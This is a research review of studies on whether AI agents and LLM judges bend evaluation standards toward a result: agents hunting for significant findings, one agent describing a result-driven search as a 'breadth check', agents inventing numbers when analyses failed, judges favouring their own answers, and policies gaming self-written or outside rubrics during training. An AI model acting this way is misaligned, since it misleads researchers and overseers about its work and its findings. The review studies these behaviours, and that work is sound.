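### Data analysts that see the results first

An analyst testing whether a policy worked has to choose which outcome to measure, which sample to include and which other factors to control for. These choices set the standard of evidence, as did the parents' choice of which research method to trust in the day-care study. An analyst who makes them after seeing the results can pick the combination that gives the most striking finding. Researchers increasingly leave such choices to AI agents, which are models that can run programs and work through many steps.

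Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four recent models data from imaginary trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. They asked the models for "one compelling, defensible finding" and told them to explain their choice and discuss its exploratory nature. The models reported each finding with a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is 0.05 or less, so an analyst who chose one test in advance would get a significant result from about 5 per cent of these datasets.

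Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 74 per cent, GPT-6.1-Sol 88 per cent and GPT-6-Luna 98 per cent. The data covered nine outcomes, each measured at two dates, which allows 18 tests. Someone who ran 18 independent tests and reported the best would find a significant result about 60 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁸ is 0.60. Reaching 98 per cent would take about 76 independent tests, so GPT-6-Luna presumably varied the sample or the controls as well as the outcome.

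Gunsilius and colleagues also devised what amounts to a swap test for analysts. After an agent has chosen an analysis, they run it again from the start on many random subsets of the data. In some subsets the original analysis gives an impressive result and in others it doesn't. An agent that chose the analysis on principle should choose it about equally often in both. The selection multiplier measures the departure from this:

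λ = P(agent chooses the analysis, given an impressive result) / P(agent chooses the analysis)

They applied the test to data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of the minimum wage and fast-food jobs in New Jersey. Asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", GPT-6-Luna reported that a higher minimum wage had increased employment, with a p-value of 0.025. In the reruns, it chose the same analysis 12.6 per cent of the time when the result was at least as impressive as the original and 7.2 per cent of the time when it was not. This gives a multiplier of 1.72, which raises the p-value to 0.043, much weaker evidence than the agent had claimed.

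Individual choices followed the results even more closely. The agent could count all employees, only full-time ones or a mixture of full-time and part-time staff. It chose a given option at least twice as often when that option produced the most significant result, and in one case 12.6 times as often. Yet two other models, acting as reviewers, judged up to 99.5 per cent of the analyses methodologically sound. A reader checking any one analysis would probably have found nothing wrong, because the bias lay in how the agent had chosen it.

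By contrast, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 on the same data, and it wrote that it had declined to lead with the most striking of about 30 results. It sometimes recognised the famous dataset, but disguising the data barely changed its behaviour. The same model was less restrained with the imaginary employment programme, where it found something significant in 74 per cent of datasets with no effects, so a good result on one task is evidently a poor guide to how a model will behave on another.

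The agents' own accounts were also unreliable. In another test, GPT-6-Luna worked for a fictional pro-immigration think tank that wanted the most compelling finding on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six measures of support and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate", but in its log it described the wider search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". The reruns gave a multiplier of 2.42. The finding linked immigration to lower support for one form of welfare, which was unwelcome to the client, so the agent seems to have favoured a strong result over a politically convenient one.

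Older models were easier to push towards a political conclusion. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas reached opposing conclusions from the same data, and reproduced 72 per cent of the ideological gap found among human research teams. Gunsilius and colleagues got a similar result with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its persona. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that different models can also disagree without favouring any conclusion, so disagreement alone is not a sign of bias.

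The selection multipliers and the high rates of significant results all come from tests in which the user asked for something compelling, and asking for the *most* compelling finding is close to an instruction to select. These tests therefore show that current models will fit their standards to a result when a user signals that a strong result is welcome. They don't show what models do unprompted. This distinction may not be very reassuring in practice, since many researchers would like a compelling finding.

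Pressure can also lead models to make up results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers nudged agents to confirm published results by trying alternative methods. Overall accuracy held steady or improved, but when an analysis could not be completed, the agents dropped their correct assessment and made up plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

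### Do AI scientists pick flattering metrics?

The most direct test of this question found no bias towards criteria that gave better results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that carry out whole machine-learning projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task with two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with varied shapes and the other to sequences with varied colours. They then corrupted some of the test data so that results would look worse on one measure than on the other. A system biased towards favourable results would report only the measure with the better score.

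Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 both chose measures poorly, but not in ways that favoured a result. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the colour measure gave the better result. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, and sometimes replaced them with its own measures.

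The test could have missed some cases because Agent Laboratory chose its measure while planning, before it had any results to make look good. Each condition also had only ten runs, and both systems used models that are now well out of date.

The AI Scientist v2 chose easier benchmarks more often when it could see the best previous scores on them. The easiest group made up 47.1 per cent of its choices with those scores in view and 18.0 per cent without. Information about results therefore changed its criteria, though the motive is unclear. A high previous score suggests that a good result is possible, but it also leaves less room to beat the record.

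Luo and colleagues found a stronger effect when the systems chose which experiment to develop or report. They ranked five candidate experiments by their scores on training and validation data (the data used to build and tune a model), then reversed the scores on the final test data so that the lowest-ranked candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 picked that candidate 49 per cent of the time, but never picked it when the test scores were not reversed. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

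Using test data to choose the winner inflates the reported results, because the data can then no longer give an unbiased estimate. But it isn't evidence of a shifting standard, because a system that always gave heavy weight to test scores would behave this way in both conditions. The best candidate on one kind of data was also the best on the other until the researchers reversed the scores.

### Criteria, facts or only the verdict?

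The grades below depend on what each experiment measured. The grade "criteria" applies only if the standard itself changed, whether in a model's argument, its weights or its choice of analysis.

| Experiment | What changed | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade decisions in two roles | The verdict, often; criteria in the outputs quoted | Nobody counted the changes in argument |
| Reversed yes/no questions | Facts alone in about half of unfaithful pairs; criteria alone in about a fifth | The answer may not have come before the argument |
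| Hiring scores by group | Criteria, very slightly | No group consistently benefited |
| Agents asked for a compelling finding | Criteria | The user had asked for a strong result |
| AI scientists choosing between two metrics | Criteria, but with the order of the list | One system chose before seeing results |
| AI scientists choosing between experiments | Only the verdict | A fixed preference for high test scores explains it |
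| Legal summaries in assigned roles | Facts | Some prompts asked for advocacy |
| Agents nudged to confirm published results | Facts, including invented ones | Overall accuracy did not fall |

The statistical agents provide the best evidence that models fit criteria to a result, because the researchers varied the result and measured how the choice of analysis changed. The upgrade experiment would be nearly as informative if experimenters also asked the model, in each role, how large a lead would justify switching, both before and after showing it the scores. If the two roles gave similar answers before seeing the scores and different answers afterwards, that would show that the scores had changed the standard, and by how much.

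## Do models' own rubrics favour their own answers?

A model may write a rubric, answer the question, and then mark its own answer and other models' answers. If its own answer scores highest, the model may have slanted the rubric, marked its own answer too generously, or written the best answer.

Bias can affect the result when the model writes the criteria, when it applies them, or when it settles conflicts between them. Take the earlier example, in which answer A is more accurate, answer B is clearer, and A wins by 7.0 to 5.8 when accuracy counts for 60 per cent. A judge that had written B could still make B win in any of these ways:

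| Where the bias enters | What the judge does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Adds brevity, at which B is better, and weights all three criteria equally | B wins by 6.7 to 5.3 |
| Application | Keeps the rubric but marks B's accuracy as 8 instead of 5 | B wins by 7.6 to 7.0 |
| Conflicts | Uses a rubric that gives no weights, and decides that clarity matters more | B wins |

A model helps set the standard when it writes criteria or settles conflicts between them, so motivated criterion selection could occur at either step, but not when the model applies the criteria. Most research on self-preference concerns how models apply criteria or judge without a rubric, so it provides little evidence about whether a model's criteria favour its own answers.

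### Passing one's own failures

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by José Pombal, Ricardo Rei and André Martins, tests only how models apply criteria, because every judge was given the same ready-made ones. Twelve models answered the questions and then judged one another's answers, one criterion at a time. In two of the three sets of questions, a program could check the criteria. IFEval uses simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, and LiveCodeBench uses tests that code must pass. For these sets, the researchers knew when a judge had passed an answer that failed.

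They compared how often each judge made this mistake for itself and for models from other families:

R = (share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

If a judge passes 12 per cent of its own failures and 8 per cent of other models' failures, its ratio is 1.5. The ratio is 1 for a judge with no self-preference, however lenient it is.

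| Judge | R on IFEval | R on LiveCodeBench | R on HealthBench | Extra points for itself on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 | −0.2 |

On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the bias was statistically significant for only two, compared with eight on LiveCodeBench. GPT-5's ratio of 20 partly reflects its strictness towards other models. It could have passed at most 100 per cent of its own failures, so it passed at most 5 per cent of those by unrelated models. It was also the most accurate judge on that test, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct.

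A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to catch. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges got them wrong. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest, so difficulty explains only some of the bias.

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, many of them matters of opinion. A program can't check these criteria, so the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges from different model families as a reference. The last column of the table shows how far each judge overrated its own answers on a 100-point scale, after allowing for its general leniency. GPT-5 overrated its answers by 4 to 5 points, which could change the order of closely matched models. Gemma 3 4B overrated its answers by nearly 11 points and Gemma 3 12B by more than 8. But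 five of the 12 judges had ratios below 1, and both Llama models clearly judged their own answers more harshly than those of other models.

Judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication, global health and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. Negative criteria, which deduct points for a fault such as wordiness, also increased the bias, though by less. A rubric's author can therefore affect the amount of bias, even unintentionally, because a rubric with many criteria about tone leaves a model more room to favour itself than one about doses.

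A majority vote of the five judges cut the ratio for GPT-5's LiveCodeBench answers from 20 to about 4. Some bias remained, partly because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Longer reasoning did not reduce GPT-5's or Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias on IFEval.

### Does self-preference survive with newer models?

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 620 questions from practising US physicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered every question, then scored and ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. All eight favoured their own answers, including models whose answers were among the weakest.

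The judges scored the answers on five criteria they were given, but their rankings did not have to follow those scores. The bias in the rankings could therefore have come from how the judges applied the criteria or settled conflicts between them, but not from writing the criteria. The bias persisted when judges ranked the answers without a rubric.

It is unclear whether models favour their own answers because they recognise them. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges to guess which answers were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for answers the judges recognised and 0.72 for those they did not. But when Ansari and colleagues told the judges who had written each answer, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 positions. Perhaps seeing the names made the judges more careful to avoid bias.

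*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no self-preference. Judges using GPT-5.6 Luna and a fixed rubric gave Luna's answers an average score of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886. Judges using Sonnet 5 gave the two sets averages only 0.003 apart. The study included just one model from each family, but it is a good reason not to assume that every judge with a rubric will favour its own answers.

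### When the model's answer really is better

A strong model should often prefer its own answer, because that answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated this justified self-preference from the harmful kind by using mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven models compared their answers with those of seven others, without a rubric. The study therefore tests whether judges favour their own answers, but it cannot show whether criteria contribute to that preference.

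When one answer was right and the other wrong, the strongest models were usually correct to prefer their own. On mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97 per cent of the time. But when its answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it still preferred its own 86 per cent of the time.

These figures are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 such comparisons, and it chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. When it chooses its own answer, it is justified about 96 per cent of the time, yet it still favours its own answer in 80 per cent of the cases where that answer is wrong.

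A model might defend a mistake because the answer is its own, or because it still doesn't know the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, repeated this experiment and three others to try to separate these explanations. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, self-preference could not be the reason.

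About half of the earlier results lost statistical significance under this test. On reading-comprehension questions, for example, Llama 4 Scout had chosen its own wrong answers 35.3 per cent of the time, but this was only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Other biases remained substantial, such as Gemma 2 9B's 22.9-point bias towards its own inferior answers on a set of general requests.

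The remaining bias may not come from authorship either. Two models can be wrong in different ways, and a judge that has made a particular error is likely to find the same error convincing in another model's answer. A stricter test would compare the judge's answer with another model's answer containing the same mistake.

Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this reduction after adding their control. Extra reasoning also showed no benefit on IFEval, so it is a doubtful remedy.

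### Conflicts that the rubric leaves open

A rubric that lists accuracy and clarity without weights does not settle whether A or B should win, because A wins only if accuracy gets more than 3/7 of the weight. If the rubric requires accuracy to count for at least half, A always wins. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge should name a winner only if the same answer wins under every weighting the rubric allows. Otherwise, the judge should state its extra assumption. They call choosing a winner without stating that assumption "silent value completion".

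The researchers gave judges the correct result on each of five criteria, to test how they settle conflicts between criteria without also testing how they mark. In one pair of answers, for example, only the first was complete and only the second was concise, and the two were equal on the other three criteria. The instructions let a judge name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They explicitly banned counting which answer met more criteria.

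Six small or medium-sized open models, with reasoning switched off, correctly judged every pair that had no conflict, but picked unsupported winners in 9 to 81 per cent of the 1,345 conflicts. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, the models chose the same winner in 577 cases in total. In all 577, they had chosen the answer that met more criteria, which the instructions forbade.

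The 81 per cent figure for GLM-4-9B overstates how often the model had a consistent preference. In more than half of all conflicts, it chose an answer by its position, so it picked a different one when the order changed.

Reasoning almost eliminated unsupported choices when models had an explicit rule for resolving conflicts. Three models using reasoning made only two such choices in 9,720 judgements. But ordinary rubrics rarely contain such a rule. When GPT-6.1-Sol, a recent reasoning model, read the answers themselves without one, it named a winner in 176 of 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. In 119 of those 176, it did not state the assumption that decided the result. With the explicit rule, it named no winners.

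In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer and colleagues reported that LLM judges prioritised style over factual accuracy and safety. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give an example of what they call "implicit re-weighting" in *RubricBench*. A human-written rubric required a screenplay that named a real NFL quarterback. One answer was a screenplay about a fictional player, and the other named a real college player but was not a screenplay. The judge noted that both failed the NFL requirement, then chose the screenplay because it met four of the five criteria.

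In another of their examples, both answers met every criterion, and the judge preferred one because it fitted better with "healthy hydration practices", which the rubric did not mention. A judge can therefore add a criterion while applying a rubric.

Neither study tested whether judges resolve conflicts in favour of their own answers. Counting criteria is not favouritism in itself, because the same rule could help either side, but it lets whoever writes the rubric influence the result. For example, splitting clarity into short sentences, plain words and useful headings while keeping accuracy as one criterion makes clarity count three times as much as accuracy.

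An explicit rule doesn't remove bias from the marking either. Pan and colleagues also used real answers where four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-Sol always followed the explicit rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgements, because its own marks showed no conflict. A judge that marks its own answer generously on that answer's weaker criterion may never have to report a trade-off.

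### Why a poor rubric is not yet a partial one

Models are not yet good at writing rubrics when simply prompted to, so it is easy to mistake a poor rubric for a biased one. *RubricBench* tests how well models write rubrics by having a model judge answers with either its own rubric or one written by people. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen because they are difficult and often because the worse answer is longer or better presented. The models and the people both wrote their rubrics from the request, without using the answers.

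| Judge | Correct with no rubric | Correct with its own rubric | Correct with a human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The human rubric improved most judges' performance by about 27 percentage points. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54 per cent of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched no human criterion.

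In one case, a user asked for a program to convert any SQL query for use with MongoDB, a different kind of database. The human rubric required the answer to admit that this was unrealistic. The model's rubric instead required particular software libraries and was based on the assumption that the program had to handle every query. It therefore favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle them all over one that honestly offered a limited version.

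The size of the gap depends on how the rubric is made. Sun and colleagues nearly closed a similar gap with a bank of criteria fitted to thousands of labelled pairs. But a badly made rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubric methods cites a test in which rubrics generated by a simple method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports only moderate agreement between scores from generated and human rubrics, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.55.

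These figures don't show which side the errors help. Suppose a model writes a rubric for comparing its own answers with a rival's. Each model has the better answer in 50 of 100 pairs, and the rubric picks the wrong winner in 40. If 20 errors favour each model, each still wins 50 pairs. If 35 errors favour the rubric's author and five favour the rival, the author wins 80 pairs and the rival 20. Both rubrics are 60 per cent accurate, but only the second favours its author.

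Missing criteria are equally ambiguous as evidence that a model favours its own answers. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol generate a large pool of criteria for four legal reviews of company documents. The pool covered 87.6 per cent of the criteria in rubrics written by senior professionals. The 60 criteria that an automatic method ranked highest covered only 34.9 per cent, whereas 60 chosen by consulting the professionals' rubrics covered the full 87.6 per cent.

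The method ranked ideas higher if they recurred often in the pool, so it could miss an important point that appeared only once. It did not use any answers, so it could not have tailored the selection to one of them. The results come from only four tasks, and the same model decided which criteria matched. Still, they suggest that a model can think of a criterion and leave it out of the finished rubric. If a model's rubric omits the one criterion its own answer fails, an auditor should check whether an earlier draft included it.

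### One model's rubric in another model's hands

If models understand criteria differently, a rubric might suit the model that wrote it only because other models can't apply it properly. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) examined this by having several models score the same texts with rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3.

For conversations, judges agreed fairly well. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 for Llama's criteria. It varied more for GPT-4o's criteria, from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. For summaries of biomedical papers, agreement was below 0.2 on every criterion from either model.

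Siro and colleagues conclude that models interpret their own rubrics more consistently than those of other models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they measured a model's consistency with itself by giving it the same rubric with and without worked examples, and any judge is likely to agree with itself more than with another judge. The low agreement on biomedical summaries is more worrying, because changing the judge there could alter the result as much as changing the rubric.

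The study varies who writes the rubric and who applies it, but not who writes the answers. It therefore measures how reliably models use rubrics and cannot show whether a rubric favours its author's own answers.

### Models that set their own exams

The closest evidence that a model can write a standard that favours itself comes from test questions rather than criteria. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write texts in languages with relatively little online material, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated each set of texts into English, and the model that had written the texts scored the translations. Each model had the best average rank over four languages on its own test.

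| Translator | Test by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Test by GPT-4.1 | Test by Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

To separate the effect of setting the test from the effect of marking it, Xu and colleagues also scored the translations with an independent program. GPT-4.1 still ranked 0.24 places better on its own texts than on its rivals' texts, compared with 0.29 when the test setters did the marking. Claude's advantage fell from 0.55 places to 0.09 with independent scoring. The texts therefore account for most of GPT-4.1's advantage, while Claude's came mostly from the marking.

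This bias could arise without intent. Each model tended to repeat its own phrases and patterns, which were then easier for it to translate. More varied texts partly reduced the bias. But when a model also had to supply a reference translation of each text, it wrote texts that it could translate better. This looks more like choosing a standard it can meet, though a model might do it only because it cannot translate the harder sentences it would otherwise have written.

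*Silencer* (2025), another study of benchmarks written by models, found that some models do worse than expected on these benchmarks in general, whichever model wrote them. A model's score on its own test or rubric therefore means little without its scores on those written by other models.

### The experiment still to be done

No study found so far varies both who wrote the rubric and who wrote the answers. Many projects also could not separate the effect of writing a rubric from the effect of applying it, because the same model does both, as GPT-4.1 does in Zhang and colleagues' *Chasing the Tail*.

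In the simplest version of the missing experiment, two models, M and N, answer several hundred questions. Each also writes a rubric for every question without seeing any answers. A judge from a third family, or preferably a panel of people, then marks all the answers against both sets of rubrics without knowing who wrote what. If S(r, a) is the average score that model a's answers receive under model r's rubrics, the self-favouring effect is

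E = [S(M, M) − S(M, N)] − [S(N, M) − S(N, N)]

| | M's answers | N's answers | M's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's rubrics | 78 | 70 | +8 |
| N's rubrics | 71 | 73 | −2 |

In this invented example, E is 8 − (−2), or 10 points. If M's answers were simply better, M would lead by about the same amount under both sets of rubrics, and E would be close to zero.

The subtraction also accounts for one model writing easier criteria, which would raise every model's scores. This matters because *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a program can predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the wording of the rubric, without seeing the answer.

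A positive E would show that models' rubrics favour their own answers, but would not prove motivated criterion selection. A model that treats headings as part of a good answer will probably use headings in its answer and reward them in its rubric. The rubric would then favour the answer because both reflect the same idea of quality, even if the model had no preference for its own answer.

The experimenters could add a swap test to separate shared taste from favouritism. They would show M both answers before it writes the rubric, and vary which one they label as M's. Only favouritism should make the criteria suit whichever answer is labelled as M's, even when N wrote it.

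## What happens when a model is trained on criteria it helped to write?

A slanted rubric can make the wrong answer win a single comparison. In training, the scores also change the model, and the changed model may then write the next rubric. Training can therefore teach a model to write criteria it can easily meet, even if it had no such tendency at first.

The training loop has four steps:

1. The policy (the model in training) makes several attempts at the same request.
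2. People, another model or the policy itself write the criteria. A policy that writes its own may do so before or after it answers.
3. A judge marks each answer against the criteria, and a formula turns the marks into a reward.
4. The training program adjusts the policy so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The loop then repeats with new requests.

Many projects decide what counts as a high reward by comparing attempts within a group. If Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, the advantage of that attempt is

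Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

### Why easy criteria pay

Suppose a policy attempts a request four times, each time writing a rubric and then an answer. The four answers are equally good. In three attempts the policy writes eight demanding criteria, and in the fourth it writes four easy ones, such as answering in English and staying on topic.

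| Attempt | Criteria written | Criteria met | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 8 demanding | 6 | 0.75 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 4 easy | 4 | 1.00 | +1.73 |

Only the fourth attempt has a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to write short, easy rubrics. This doesn't require any plan to cheat, because training reinforces whatever came before a high reward.

The policy gains here because the program compares attempts marked against different rubrics. If the attempts shared one rubric, adding an easy criterion wouldn't help it. For example, if four answers met 4, 5, 6 and 7 of eight criteria, adding a ninth that they all met would raise the scores to 5, 6, 7 and 8 out of nine and leave every advantage the same. A shared rubric can still be slanted, but only through criteria that some answers meet and others don't.

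A model can exploit a rubric it did not choose. For example, it might learn that the judge rewards headings and disclaimers, and add them to every answer. This is reward hacking, but it changes only the model's answers. A model that writes its own criteria can also change the standard those answers are judged by, which makes it possible to choose criteria that favour a conclusion it already prefers.

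A model can also set standards too low by mistake, even when nobody gains from it. In *OS-Themis* (2026), a system for rewarding agents that operate apps through the screen, a model chooses the milestones that count as success. A second model audits these choices because the first may miss an important step or set too lenient a test. The paper warns that wrongly passing a failed attempt is especially harmful in training because it reinforces the wrong behaviour.

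### Limiting the number of criteria

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write a rubric and then an answer that follows it. They recognised that the model could raise its reward by writing "a minimal set of trivial and easily satisfied criteria", so they combined three rewards:

R = 0.3 R_outside + 0.5 R_own + 0.2 R_format

R_outside measures how well the answer meets a label-conditioned rubric from the OpenRubrics dataset. R_own measures how well the answer meets the model's own rubric. For an output in the right format with n criteria,

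R_format = max(0, 1 − |n − 10| / 5)

This reward is highest at 10 criteria and falls to zero at 5 and at 15.

The limit makes short rubrics less attractive, but it doesn't remove the incentive to write easy ones. Suppose the model writes ten equally weighted criteria and its answer fails three. It earns 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.55, from its own rubric and the format combined. Leaving out the three failed criteria would have earned it 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.58, and replacing them with three trivial ones would have earned it 0.70.

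The outside rubric offers some indirect protection. The judge applies it to the model's answer, not to the criteria the model wrote, but the model writes those criteria before its answer, so a useless set should lead to a worse answer and a lower score on the outside rubric.

Yu and colleagues also trained a version without the limit. On average, its rubrics shrank from between 6.5 and 8.3 criteria, depending on the test, to about 4. Scores hardly changed on two tests of following explicit instructions, but fell from 50.1 to 45.6 per cent on EvalAgent, a set of open-ended tasks. The short rubrics tended to merge several requirements into one broad criterion. This lost detail, but it was not quite the gaming that Yu and colleagues feared, because a broad criterion can be harder to meet than a narrow one.

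They found a clearer problem when they rewarded the model only for meeting its own criteria. They measured the quality of the rubrics by having a separate judge use them to choose between answers in a standard test of reward models.

| Source of the reward | Average on three instruction-following tests | EvalAgent | Judge's accuracy with the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | – | 71.7 |
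| Outside rubric | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6 |
| Own rubric | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6 |

When the model was trained only to satisfy its own rubrics, it became better at following instructions, but its rubrics became less useful to a judge. The judge's accuracy fell from 72.4 to 65.1 per cent on questions of fact and from 66.2 to 58.4 per cent on safety, though it rose on mathematics. Yu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics had become cues for the model's own writing and were no longer good general standards. They did not test whether a judge using those rubrics would favour the model's answers over those of other models.

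### Rewarding criteria that track correct answers

Another approach is to reward a model for writing useful criteria. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. A model attempts each problem several times. The same model, with a different prompt, reads the problem and an attempt and writes criteria for good reasoning. A separate model, which training does not change, decides which attempts meet each criterion.

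A criterion counts only if it passes two tests. Meeting it must have a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer, and some attempts must meet it while others don't. This invented example has eight attempts, four of them correct:

| Criterion | Correct attempts that meet it | Wrong attempts that meet it | Correlation | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the result by a second method | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
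| Numbers each step | 2 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Expresses no doubt | 1 | 3 | −0.5 | No |
| Stays on the question | 4 | 4 | None, as nothing varies | No |

The model's reward for writing criteria is the share of them that count. A trivial criterion, which every attempt meets, does not count and so lowers that share. This removes the incentive to write trivial criteria, which Think-with-Rubrics leaves in place because it only limits the number of criteria.

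The model receives 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus between 0 and 1 for reasoning that meets the valid criteria. A wrong answer can therefore score at most 0 and a correct one at least 1, so the model cannot make up for a wrong answer by choosing convenient criteria.

This method scored 0.4 to 3.1 percentage points higher than training on correct answers alone in 11 of 14 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. In a separate experiment, Sheng and colleagues rewarded the model only for meeting its criteria, and its mathematics still improved, whereas it did not improve with random rewards. But the correct answers still determined which criteria counted, so the model was not improving by its own standards alone.

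Sheng and colleagues also removed the reward for valid criteria. The link between meeting the criteria and being correct then stopped strengthening, and the model met its criteria more and more easily. With the reward in place, the link grew stronger and the criteria became harder to meet. Without the reward, the model may have written easier criteria, or it may have got better at meeting the same kind.

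A correlation can also arise by chance. In the example above, a criterion that four of the eight attempts met at random would pass about 24 per cent of the time. The correlation also doesn't show that meeting a criterion helped. Short solutions may be correct more often because the policy writes them when it finds an easy route. If so, rewarding brevity wouldn't improve its reasoning.

The method's greatest limitation is that it needs correct answers. Sheng and colleagues say they don't know whether it works on tasks where nobody can check the result, but developers need rubrics most for those tasks.

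### Gaming a rubric someone else wrote

A policy can hack its reward even if it didn't help write the rubric, because it can still learn which mistakes the judge makes and which faults the rubric omits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured these two problems separately, using existing rubrics for medical and scientific questions.

To measure the judge's mistakes, they had a panel of three stronger models mark the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give credit, and calculated what share the whole panel rejected:

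exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all new credits)

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 per cent on science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate did not rise and stayed between 15 and 28 per cent. The most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was giving credit for a criterion when only one of its two required elements was present.

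In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested more directly how loosely judges can apply a criterion. They took 1,000 answers that had received credit and deleted the content that had supposedly earned it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 per cent. A policy can therefore collect credit without meeting the criterion.

A better judge does not help when the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model before and after training on medical questions with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged the answers without them.

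When scored on a seven-point scale without the rubrics, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help to explain this, because 90.2 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6 per cent to errors or other things it should avoid. A model can often score higher under such a rubric by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is correlational, and they ran each training configuration only once.

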